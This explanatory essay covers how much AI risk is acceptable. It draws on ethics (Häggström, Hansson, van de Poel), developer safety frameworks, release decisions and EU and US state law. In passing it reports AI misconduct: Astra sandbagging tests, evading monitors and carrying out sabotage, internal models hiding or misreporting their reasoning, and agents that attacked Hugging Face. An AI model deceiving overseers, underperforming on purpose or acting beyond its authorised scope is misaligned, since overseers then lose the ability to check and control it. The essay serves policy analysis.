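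Häggström's position is close to the stronger version. He puts the current risk of extinction from AI well into double-digit percentages and admits that others can contest this, but he wants developers to show that the risk is small before a release. Societies usually make technologies safe by learning from accidents. They can't learn from an accident that kills everyone, and proof of the danger could come too late.

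The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because precautions carry risks too. In the invented case, withholding the model would lead to 50 deaths, so a developer could not prove that either releasing or withholding it is safe. The Rio version avoids this problem but gives little guidance on which measures to take, since people who disagree about the danger will also disagree about which measures are cost-effective.

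Defenders of the principle can limit it to harm from which society couldn't recover. This removes most of the conflict, because few precautions risk ending civilisation. But the limited principle doesn't cover the invented release, since a country can recover from an attack that kills 10,000 people. It applies to possible extinction, though people disagree about how much evidence should trigger it.

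### Consent and fair treatment

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks a family of three, the taxi's passengers, whether to jump the gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing the family. Häggström writes that Sam Altman, by contrast, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives a new OpenAI model might endanger.

In medicine, informed consent means that a patient accepts a risk after a doctor has explained it. Extending this rule to large projects creates a dilemma that Häggström takes from Hansson. If everyone on Earth could veto large projects, almost none would go ahead, and much of the progress that has made people richer would stop. If people have no veto, some bear a risk they haven't agreed to, and Hansson thinks it wrong to call this informed consent.

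Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says we have none of this now. Even if one country held such an election, its voters couldn't consent for the rest of the world.

Hansson's rule, as van de Poel quotes it, is that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". A pedestrian hasn't agreed to the danger from each passing car, but she benefits from ambulances and deliveries, and may also drive. The invented release would fail this test if its risks fell mainly on patients in countries whose hospitals couldn't afford the model. The developer could make the release more acceptable under Hansson's rule by giving those hospitals access and helping them repair their systems, even if the total risk stayed the same. Expected-value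 rules don't count such a change as an improvement.

Hansson's rule is harder to apply to extinction. Someone might argue that a 2% risk of extinction works to everybody's advantage if it comes with a 98% chance of long and prosperous lives. Others would reply that no benefit to a person justifies a 2% chance of killing her and everyone she knows. The rule requires a fair share of risks and benefits, but people still have to decide which benefits are large enough to justify the risk.

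Two more of van de Poel's rules are relevant to AI. Under the first, a risk is acceptable to the extent that people could reverse, repair or compensate the harm, which nobody could do after extinction. Under the second, a risk is objectionable if it involves domination, meaning that whoever imposes it has arbitrary power over the safe options of those who bear it. On that view, a company can wrong people even by imposing a small risk, if it could have imposed a larger one at its own discretion. A regulator with the power to refuse a release would reduce this wrong even if the model stayed the same.

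### When the moral theories conflict

Van de Poel considers a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness for an official who is unsure which of these rules is right. The official assigns each moral theory a credence, which is how likely they think it is to be correct, and scores each option by how strongly each theory's reasons support it. They then choose the option with the highest average score, weighted by credence. Van de Poel illustrates the method with hypothetical scores for the choice of a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic.

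| Option | Utilitarian theory (credence 30%) | Social justice theory (50%) | Libertarian theory (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

The full lockdown scores highest. But this result assumes that a point means the same under each theory, and there is no agreed way to compare a utilitarian's points with a libertarian's. Doubling all the libertarian scores doesn't change how that theory ranks the options, but it raises "no lockdown" to 38, which makes it the highest-scoring option.

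Officials can avoid the comparison with a method that uses only rankings. Under each theory, the top-ranked option gets three points, the second gets two and the last gets one, and these points are weighted by the credence in that theory. The partial lockdown then wins with 2.3 points, against 2 for the full lockdown and 1.7 for none. So any of the three options can win with the same moral views, depending on the method of calculation.

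Van de Poel also objects that a government which follows such a calculation can't justify its choice to citizens with moral reasons. He prefers deliberation in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together, and treat their moral uncertainty as one more consideration. For example, an official who isn't sure whether consent matters more than total benefit might favour a trial release that the company can end. Deliberation of this kind gives citizens reasons they can examine and dispute. It won't always produce agreement, since two careful officials could reach different coherent views about the release.

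### Why developers use capability thresholds

Developers rarely state any of these rules. Their safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, mainly because they can test a model's abilities more easily than they can predict what criminals will do. A typical framework pairs a level of ability with safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies also share a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

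Such a pair controls risk only if someone has worked out that the safeguards are strong enough. Suppose a country will tolerate one successful AI-assisted attack on its hospitals every ten years. Criminals make 40 attempts a year, and a model at the threshold would give each a 50% chance of success. If safeguards block a share c of the attempts, the condition is

40 × 0.5 × (1 − c) ≤ 0.1, so c ≥ 99.5%.

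If criminals start making 80 attempts a year, the safeguards have to block 99.75% of them, even though the model's ability hasn't changed. A company that checks only the model's ability and whether it has installed the required safeguards would miss the change.

In December 2025, SaferAI researchers scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

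The researchers give two reasons why this matters. A company that states no tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. And if the company later accepts more risk, nobody can point to a number that it changed. A precise limit is less useful when the developer can't estimate the risk precisely. For example, an assessor who puts the risk of extinction over 50 years between 0.1% and 10% can't tell whether it exceeds the British yearly limit for individuals, which falls inside that range when applied over the same period. But a stated limit would still show whether the company and its critics disagree about the size of the risk or about how much to accept.

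The scores are limited because the researchers judged what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. A team with other views of good practice might have weighted the criteria differently. The researchers also drew the criteria from a framework that some of them had helped write.

### Releasing in stages

Past release decisions show how much depends on the unstated premise. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

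OpenAI's case for delay rested on its fears about the model and on the premise that it could publish later with little harm but could never recall the model once it was out. This is a mild form of precaution, and it doesn't require believing that the model is dangerous. It does assume that the company will learn something by waiting. Harmless use of the smaller versions was only weak evidence about the larger one, and other groups were building similar models, so the delay could protect the public only for a while.

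OpenAI relied on a different premise when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Häggström recalls that the company judged the model "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. OpenAI called for more research into these risks and released the model anyway. Justifying the release by that finding requires assuming that "probably not" is good enough. That assumption is reasonable for a small harm but much less so for the loss of control that Häggström fears.

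### A pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

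The premise here is that Anthropic should judge the risk it creates against what would happen without it. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 5% if the company continues and 5.5% if it pauses and a less careful competitor takes the lead. A policy that required a pause would then slightly increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

But a competitor can make the same calculation. If both continue, the risk stays at 5%, even if it would fall to 1% if both paused. The SaferAI researchers found in 2025 that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. The problem of the rising baseline therefore applies to training as well as release. A company making this calculation also assumes that its competitor is less careful, which it has an interest in believing.

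A conditional pause would be easier to defend if Anthropic published what would count as a significant lead and let outsiders judge whether it had one.

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Under its framework, OpenAI may not release a model rated High or above until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a Critical rating in cybersecurity, so the decision depended on the claim that the safeguards were sufficient.

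OpenAI said its safeguards had to guard against both criminal misuse of the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Whether they were sufficient depends on how they work together. In the jailbreak tests described earlier, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden requests. If each new prompt independently had that chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also needed filters, restrictions on risky accounts and monitoring to stop many of the attempts that Astra didn't refuse. It gave no figure for the remaining risk or for the most risk it would have accepted.

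OpenAI knew of weaknesses in Astra at launch. *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI responded that testers had told the model to hide in most of these cases, and that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who thinks monitoring is the most important safeguard could accept both findings and still reject the release.

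Benefits probably also influenced the decision, although the framework's rule doesn't mention them. OpenAI wrote in August that models with advanced cyber abilities should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. On this view, withholding Astra would also have harmed people. But the restrictions that made the release acceptable to OpenAI reduced the benefit. OpenAI admitted that they would prevent some legitimate work on repairing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The safeguards also use computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

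Later that month OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The company says it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The decision rested on the premise that a model which fails the standard should wait, whatever its benefits. This works like a fixed limit, but one on the model's behaviour in tests, such as whether it stays within its authorised scope, rather than on the probability of harm.

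In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science in London, found it peculiar that anyone debated OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. He said nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is persuasive, but all brakes fail sometimes, so a carmaker also needs to know what failure rate is too high. Baronchelli also noted that OpenAI had released too little information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

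Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may also have meant giving up relatively little. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the difference between the two models. A company applying the expected-benefit rule could have made the same decision, so we can't tell from the decision alone which rule OpenAI would follow if safety meant giving up much more.

Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed OpenAI's decision but said that such choices shouldn't depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at Sheffield, wanted governments to set enforceable boundaries. Both objections would hold even if OpenAI had decided correctly, because they concern who has the right to accept a risk on the public's behalf.

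### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

In November 2026 the argument moved from which models companies should release to whether they should release any new frontier models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

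The case for limiting a model to internal use depends on outside customers being the main route to harm. Keeping the model inside the company does shut out ordinary criminals and let staff watch every user. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a middle course in which outsiders get the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics, without full access to the model.

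An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The incidents of 2026 support this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and almost all of them used a model that had never been released to the public. An internal model may also do the most consequential work, such as helping to build its successor, and outsiders have fewer chances to find its faults.

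Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model adds a 1% yearly risk of disaster through misuse, and that the model's own actions carry a 0.5% risk whether or not the company releases it. Keeping the model internal cuts the total from about 1.5% to 0.5%, which is still too dangerous if the acceptable limit is 0.1%. If the company then trains a stronger model and the risk from the model's own actions rises to 2%, the total will be higher than the 1.5% from releasing the first model and stopping there.

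People who want training to stop therefore need a stronger premise than people who oppose release. They have to argue that the risk from the model's own actions is already too high, or soon will be, and that no available control would reduce it enough. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, which would defeat many current safeguards. Sources also described advanced internal models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it. But other insiders thought the control problem was fixable, and readers can't tell from anonymous accounts how common each view is or what tests it is based on.

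Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. In response, OpenAI pointed to new requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security. These actions are some evidence of restraint, but they don't show how much risk either company would accept.

### A limit that developers would share

Two days before Mills's report, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to stop competitors from pushing each other on. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model assigned the probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually came next, its perplexity is

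exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes the rest of his proposal, under which developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

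A limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is a capability threshold less directly tied to harm than a hacking test. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mostly emerge as models get better at prediction. He therefore thinks that such a limit, unlike a hacking test, could work before anyone knew which dangerous ability would come next. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the log perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, while skills in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared.

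Pachocki acknowledges serious weaknesses in the proposal. Developers test on different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Training a model to reason step by step can greatly increase its abilities without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became far more dangerous. The proposal includes "other measurements" partly for this reason, but he didn't set a first limit or a date. Developers would still have to decide how much risk to allow before they could agree on a limit, and people outside the companies would have reason to want a say.

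## What the law makes of risk assessments

Legislators have more right than a company's chief scientist to decide how much AI risk the public should bear, but they have so far settled only part of that question. To turn a claim about risk into a legal duty, they define the risk, choose a trigger that is easy to check, state what a company that meets it must do, and set a penalty. In California, the main duties apply to a company that has used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework even if nobody thinks its model is dangerous.

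### Risk judged in advance

Article 3(2) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines risk in essentially the standard way, as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. For most systems, lawmakers judged the use in advance, so nobody has to estimate probability and severity before the Act applies. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting categories. The Act bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It imposes many duties on "high-risk" systems, mainly transparency duties on chatbots and similar systems, and no binding duties on the rest.

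The high-risk list includes systems that affect people's access to jobs, education and essential services. A tool that ranks job applicants is on the list no matter how many people it ranks or how rarely it makes a mistake. The company that supplies a listed system (the "provider" in the Act) can argue that the system poses no significant risk because, for instance, it does only a narrow clerical task. But the provider can't use this exception if the system profiles people, as a ranking tool does.

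When the law sets duties by category, a company can't avoid them with a low risk estimate, and it can know them before it designs a product. But the categories fit some systems badly, so the law imposes the full set of duties on a harmless hiring tool and almost none on a dangerous use that nobody thought to list.

Once a system is classified as high-risk, its risks are assessed case by case. Under Article 9, the provider identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduces them until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

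### How the EU's test of acceptability changed

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that this requirement was unworkable if the Commission read it as strictly as it had read the same phrase in the law on medical devices. A provider can always add another safeguard, so it would never know when it had done enough.

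In 2010 the European Commission objected to a technical standard for medical devices that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a safeguard against the risk it removed. ISO later clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". An industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document. Manufacturers now meet the requirement by showing that their measures are "state of the art", which seems to mean roughly good industry practice. This leaves industry and the bodies that write standards to make the value judgements that the rule appeared to avoid.

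Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's wording, under which the residual risk had to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable". In the common law of negligence, whether someone acted reasonably depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, the cost of precautions, and how much the precautions would reduce the activity's usefulness. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths, but it would make cars almost useless. Reasonableness can also be the stricter test, because a system whose risk is still far too high for its benefits is unacceptable even if the provider has done everything possible.

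They acknowledge the strong objection that engineers would be making political judgements for companies that save money by judging risks leniently. In response, they propose weighting the test towards safety, with "as low as reasonably practicable" as one option, and having regulators and affected people guide the judgement.

The final Act goes about halfway towards what they wanted. Providers must reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", which was Parliament's phrase. Their measures must be "appropriate and targeted", and they need to address only risks they can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. But lawmakers left the word "reasonably" out of the judgement of whether risks are acceptable, and they dropped Parliament's reference to involving experts and outside stakeholders.

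If a safeguard would cost €5 million and prevent one minor injury in a century, a provider could fairly easily justify omitting it under Parliament's wording. Under the final wording, the safeguard is technically feasible, so the provider would have to rely on the surrounding provisions about balance and proportion to justify omitting it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "technically feasible" would need to be softened in this way to work.

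### Value choices left to companies and standards bodies

Even a clear rule about costs wouldn't tell a provider what counts as harm to a fundamental right. Orwat and colleagues call this "normative ambiguity". People can interpret values such as dignity, privacy, fairness and the common good in different ways, so an assessor has to choose an interpretation before measuring anything.

In an invented example, a hiring tool screens 100 applicants from group A, 50 of them qualified, and 100 from group B, 20 of them qualified. A tool that picked exactly the 70 qualified people would make no mistakes about individuals, but it would select group B at 40% of group A's rate, below the 80% in the American standard described earlier. A tool that picked 35 from each group would remove that gap, but it would reject 15 qualified people from group A and accept 15 unqualified people from group B. Which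 tool carries the greater risk of discrimination depends on what fairness requires, and no one can settle that by collecting more data about the tools.

Orwat and colleagues list further choices of this kind, including how to add up different harms, which metrics to use, how to balance conflicting values and how much risk to accept. Under the Act, most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, and they can use technical standards to do so. Companies and standards bodies can therefore end up making choices about citizens' rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that people from the technology industry typically dominate the standards bodies, which have little experience of human rights.

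Orwat and colleagues worry that these choices lack democratic legitimacy. They also warn that a provider that chose one interpretation in good faith could lose a later court case over it. They recommend further political processes and scientific debate. Legislators can't choose a fairness measure for every product, so they will probably have to share some of the work with private bodies. The case for a public decision is strongest where the same choice recurs in thousands of systems, as in hiring.

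Anyone who thinks a system breaks the Act can complain to a national authority. Under certain conditions the authority can evaluate the system, demand changes, prohibit it or recall it. It can also order measures against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous, so a good risk assessment is not a complete defence.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

A general-purpose model has no single use to put on a list, so the Act has separate rules for the most capable ones. These rules cover "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to these models' capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, and the risk can spread through products built on the models. The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a probability.

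The Act uses computing power as its trigger, rather than a probability. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would meet this threshold in Europe but wouldn't count as a frontier model in California. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

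Companies may sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code goes further than the Act on risk acceptance. For each systemic risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. It justifies how it will use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allows a safety margin. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for example by adding safeguards or restricting access, and then reassess them.

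A signatory that finds its own model too dangerous has therefore agreed not to go ahead. But the company chooses the criteria, and lenient criteria make that finding less likely. The Commission can contest the result. It can demand information, conduct its own evaluation of the model, require the company to restrict or recall the model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

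### California's figures for deaths and damage

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for severity, while the EU uses general terms. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial online copy of the law, a "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't define "material", so how probable the harm must be is still a matter of judgement.

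The threshold for the number of deaths was a political choice, since people could agree on all the facts and still prefer different figures. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives a threshold of 100 people, and its analysis of a later version gives 50.

The limit also applies only to incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. If a gang directed a model step by step through an attack on hospitals that killed 200 people, the definition would probably not cover it, because humans were overseeing the attack. The definition would also exclude ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each.

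The legislature also chose a baseline. Information that a model gives out doesn't count if people can find it in much the same form from a source that isn't a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a danger because a rival's model already gives the same answers. This avoids the problem of the rising baseline for information, but not for other kinds of help.

The developer makes the assessment, using thresholds it chose. It publishes a summary when it releases a new model and regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risk from internal use. The law doesn't forbid releasing a model that the developer has found dangerous. But it requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a company that has promised there not to release such a model breaks the law if it releases one. The company can still withdraw the promise,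 as long as it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company that dropped a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did, would have to explain the change but wouldn't need permission.

Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.01% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. The Attorney General can act against a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but not if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. An outsider who thinks an honest assessment is wrong has no procedure for overturning it.

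California's AI law newly protects employees from retaliation for reporting a serious danger, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed this group. An engineer on another team who noticed a fault would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

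Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most kinds of incident on the law's list involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so it would qualify only if a model deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, but nobody had designed it to make them deceive OpenAI, so a company and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether such a case has to be reported.

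### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment published by the New York State Senate replaced that version with one close to California's law, including the same definition of catastrophic risk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the thresholds for computing power and revenue also match California's.

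The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will review the reports, and large developers must register with it and pay its costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public can't sue under the act.

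Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first American law to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors. The annual audits begin in 2028. Companies will have to publish redacted versions of the audit reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

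These auditors will check whether a developer complies with the law and with its own framework. If a framework allows the release of a model with a 5% chance of helping someone build a weapon, and the developer follows the framework, the auditors could find no violations. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois law with American securities law, which requires companies to disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. The comparison is apt up to a point, but unlike an investor, who can decline to buy a share, a person killed in an attack may never have used the model.

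| Law | Who assesses the risk | Who can contest the assessment | What follows from a finding of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Usually the provider | National authorities, to which anyone can complain | The provider must reduce the risk; an authority can prohibit or recall the system |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The developer | The Commission | Signatories of the Code must not proceed until the risk is acceptable; the Commission can restrict or recall the model |
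| California | The developer | The Attorney General, over false statements or broken commitments | Whatever the developer's framework requires |
| New York | The developer | The Attorney General, on similar grounds | Whatever the developer's framework requires |
| Illinois | The developer | The Attorney General; auditors check compliance from 2028 | Whatever the developer's framework requires |

The state laws may not last in this form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The Illinois law allows federal rules to replace parts of it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer will be able to rely on a federal standard that matches the state's requirements for incident reports, risk assessments and audits.

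### California's first year

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. Its title refers to an approach in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report notes that break-ins by AI models during the law's first year turned hypothetical risks into documented ones.

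The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step. It says California still needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models, must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Officials still have to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and which incident reports to examine first. Several contributors to the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well, but not all of them are independent.

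It is less clear whether anyone is verifying the companies' claims. Before SB 315 was signed, Akerman wrote that neither California nor New York yet had a clear mechanism for checking that developers follow their frameworks. An early draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. In September 2026, California partly returned to the idea with two new laws that, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, create a framework for independent audits and a registry of auditors.

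The public also has little to judge the first year by. The state's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027, and it will not name companies. A low count could reflect the law's narrow definition of an incident as well as the gaps in reporting described earlier.

### How much evidence a law needs

California adopted SB 53 after a dispute about evidence. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes his call for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew on historical analysis, modelling and simulations as well as empirical research. On that view, legislators can have evidence of a catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens.

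Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, that scientific understanding, not hype, should inform policy, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. They set no single standard of proof, since different fields of policy accept different kinds of evidence. They think enough is already known to justify more testing before release, more disclosure of safety practices, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers. For a rule that restricted models directly, they would want credible evidence about the risk and about whether the rule would work.

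*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is indispensable but warns that people can use the demand for it to delay action. It compares the AI debate with those over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when industries called for more proof while the harm continued. A very high standard of proof also biases policy towards harms that are easy to measure and away from those that are new or slow to appear. AI companies hold much of the evidence, so a legislature that waits for it before requiring disclosure could wait indefinitely.

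They therefore propose 15 regulatory goals for producing and examining evidence, such as incident reporting, documentation and outside scrutiny. They would accept a plausible risk and a lack of information as sufficient grounds for rules like these. They would ask for more before a government limits what companies may build, but they would not demand proof that could exist only after the harm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The report sets no threshold for action and leaves the choice of policy to governments.

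Whether lawmakers should act now or wait for evidence can depend on how long the evidence takes to arrive and how long a needless rule takes to repeal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is, a strict rule would save $40 billion a year after its own costs. If it isn't, the rule would waste $3 billion a year. Waiting then costs an average of $4 billion for each year until the evidence arrives, and acting now costs an average of $2.7 billion for each year until lawmakers can repeal a needless rule. If the evidence takes one year and repeal another five, waiting costs $4 billion and acting now costs $16.2 billion. If the evidence takes ten years and repeal another two, waiting costs $40 billion and acting now costs $32.4 billion.

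So people who agree about the danger can disagree about the law because they have different views on how quickly evidence will arrive or how easily governments repeal bad rules. The calculation also leaves out irreversible harms, which would be a reason to act early.

This helps explain why both sides support laws that produce evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues, however, that SB 53 falls far short of protecting the public from catastrophe. The group notes that several developers have reported a growing risk that their models could help people create biological threats. It considers these reports already enough to justify stronger duties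 than disclosure.

Reporting laws can shorten the wait only if the reports contain what legislators need. The state laws don't require developers to report most near misses, because most of the listed incidents must involve an injury or worse. Legislatures would get more evidence before a catastrophe if they required reports of break-ins like those of 2026, even if no one was hurt.
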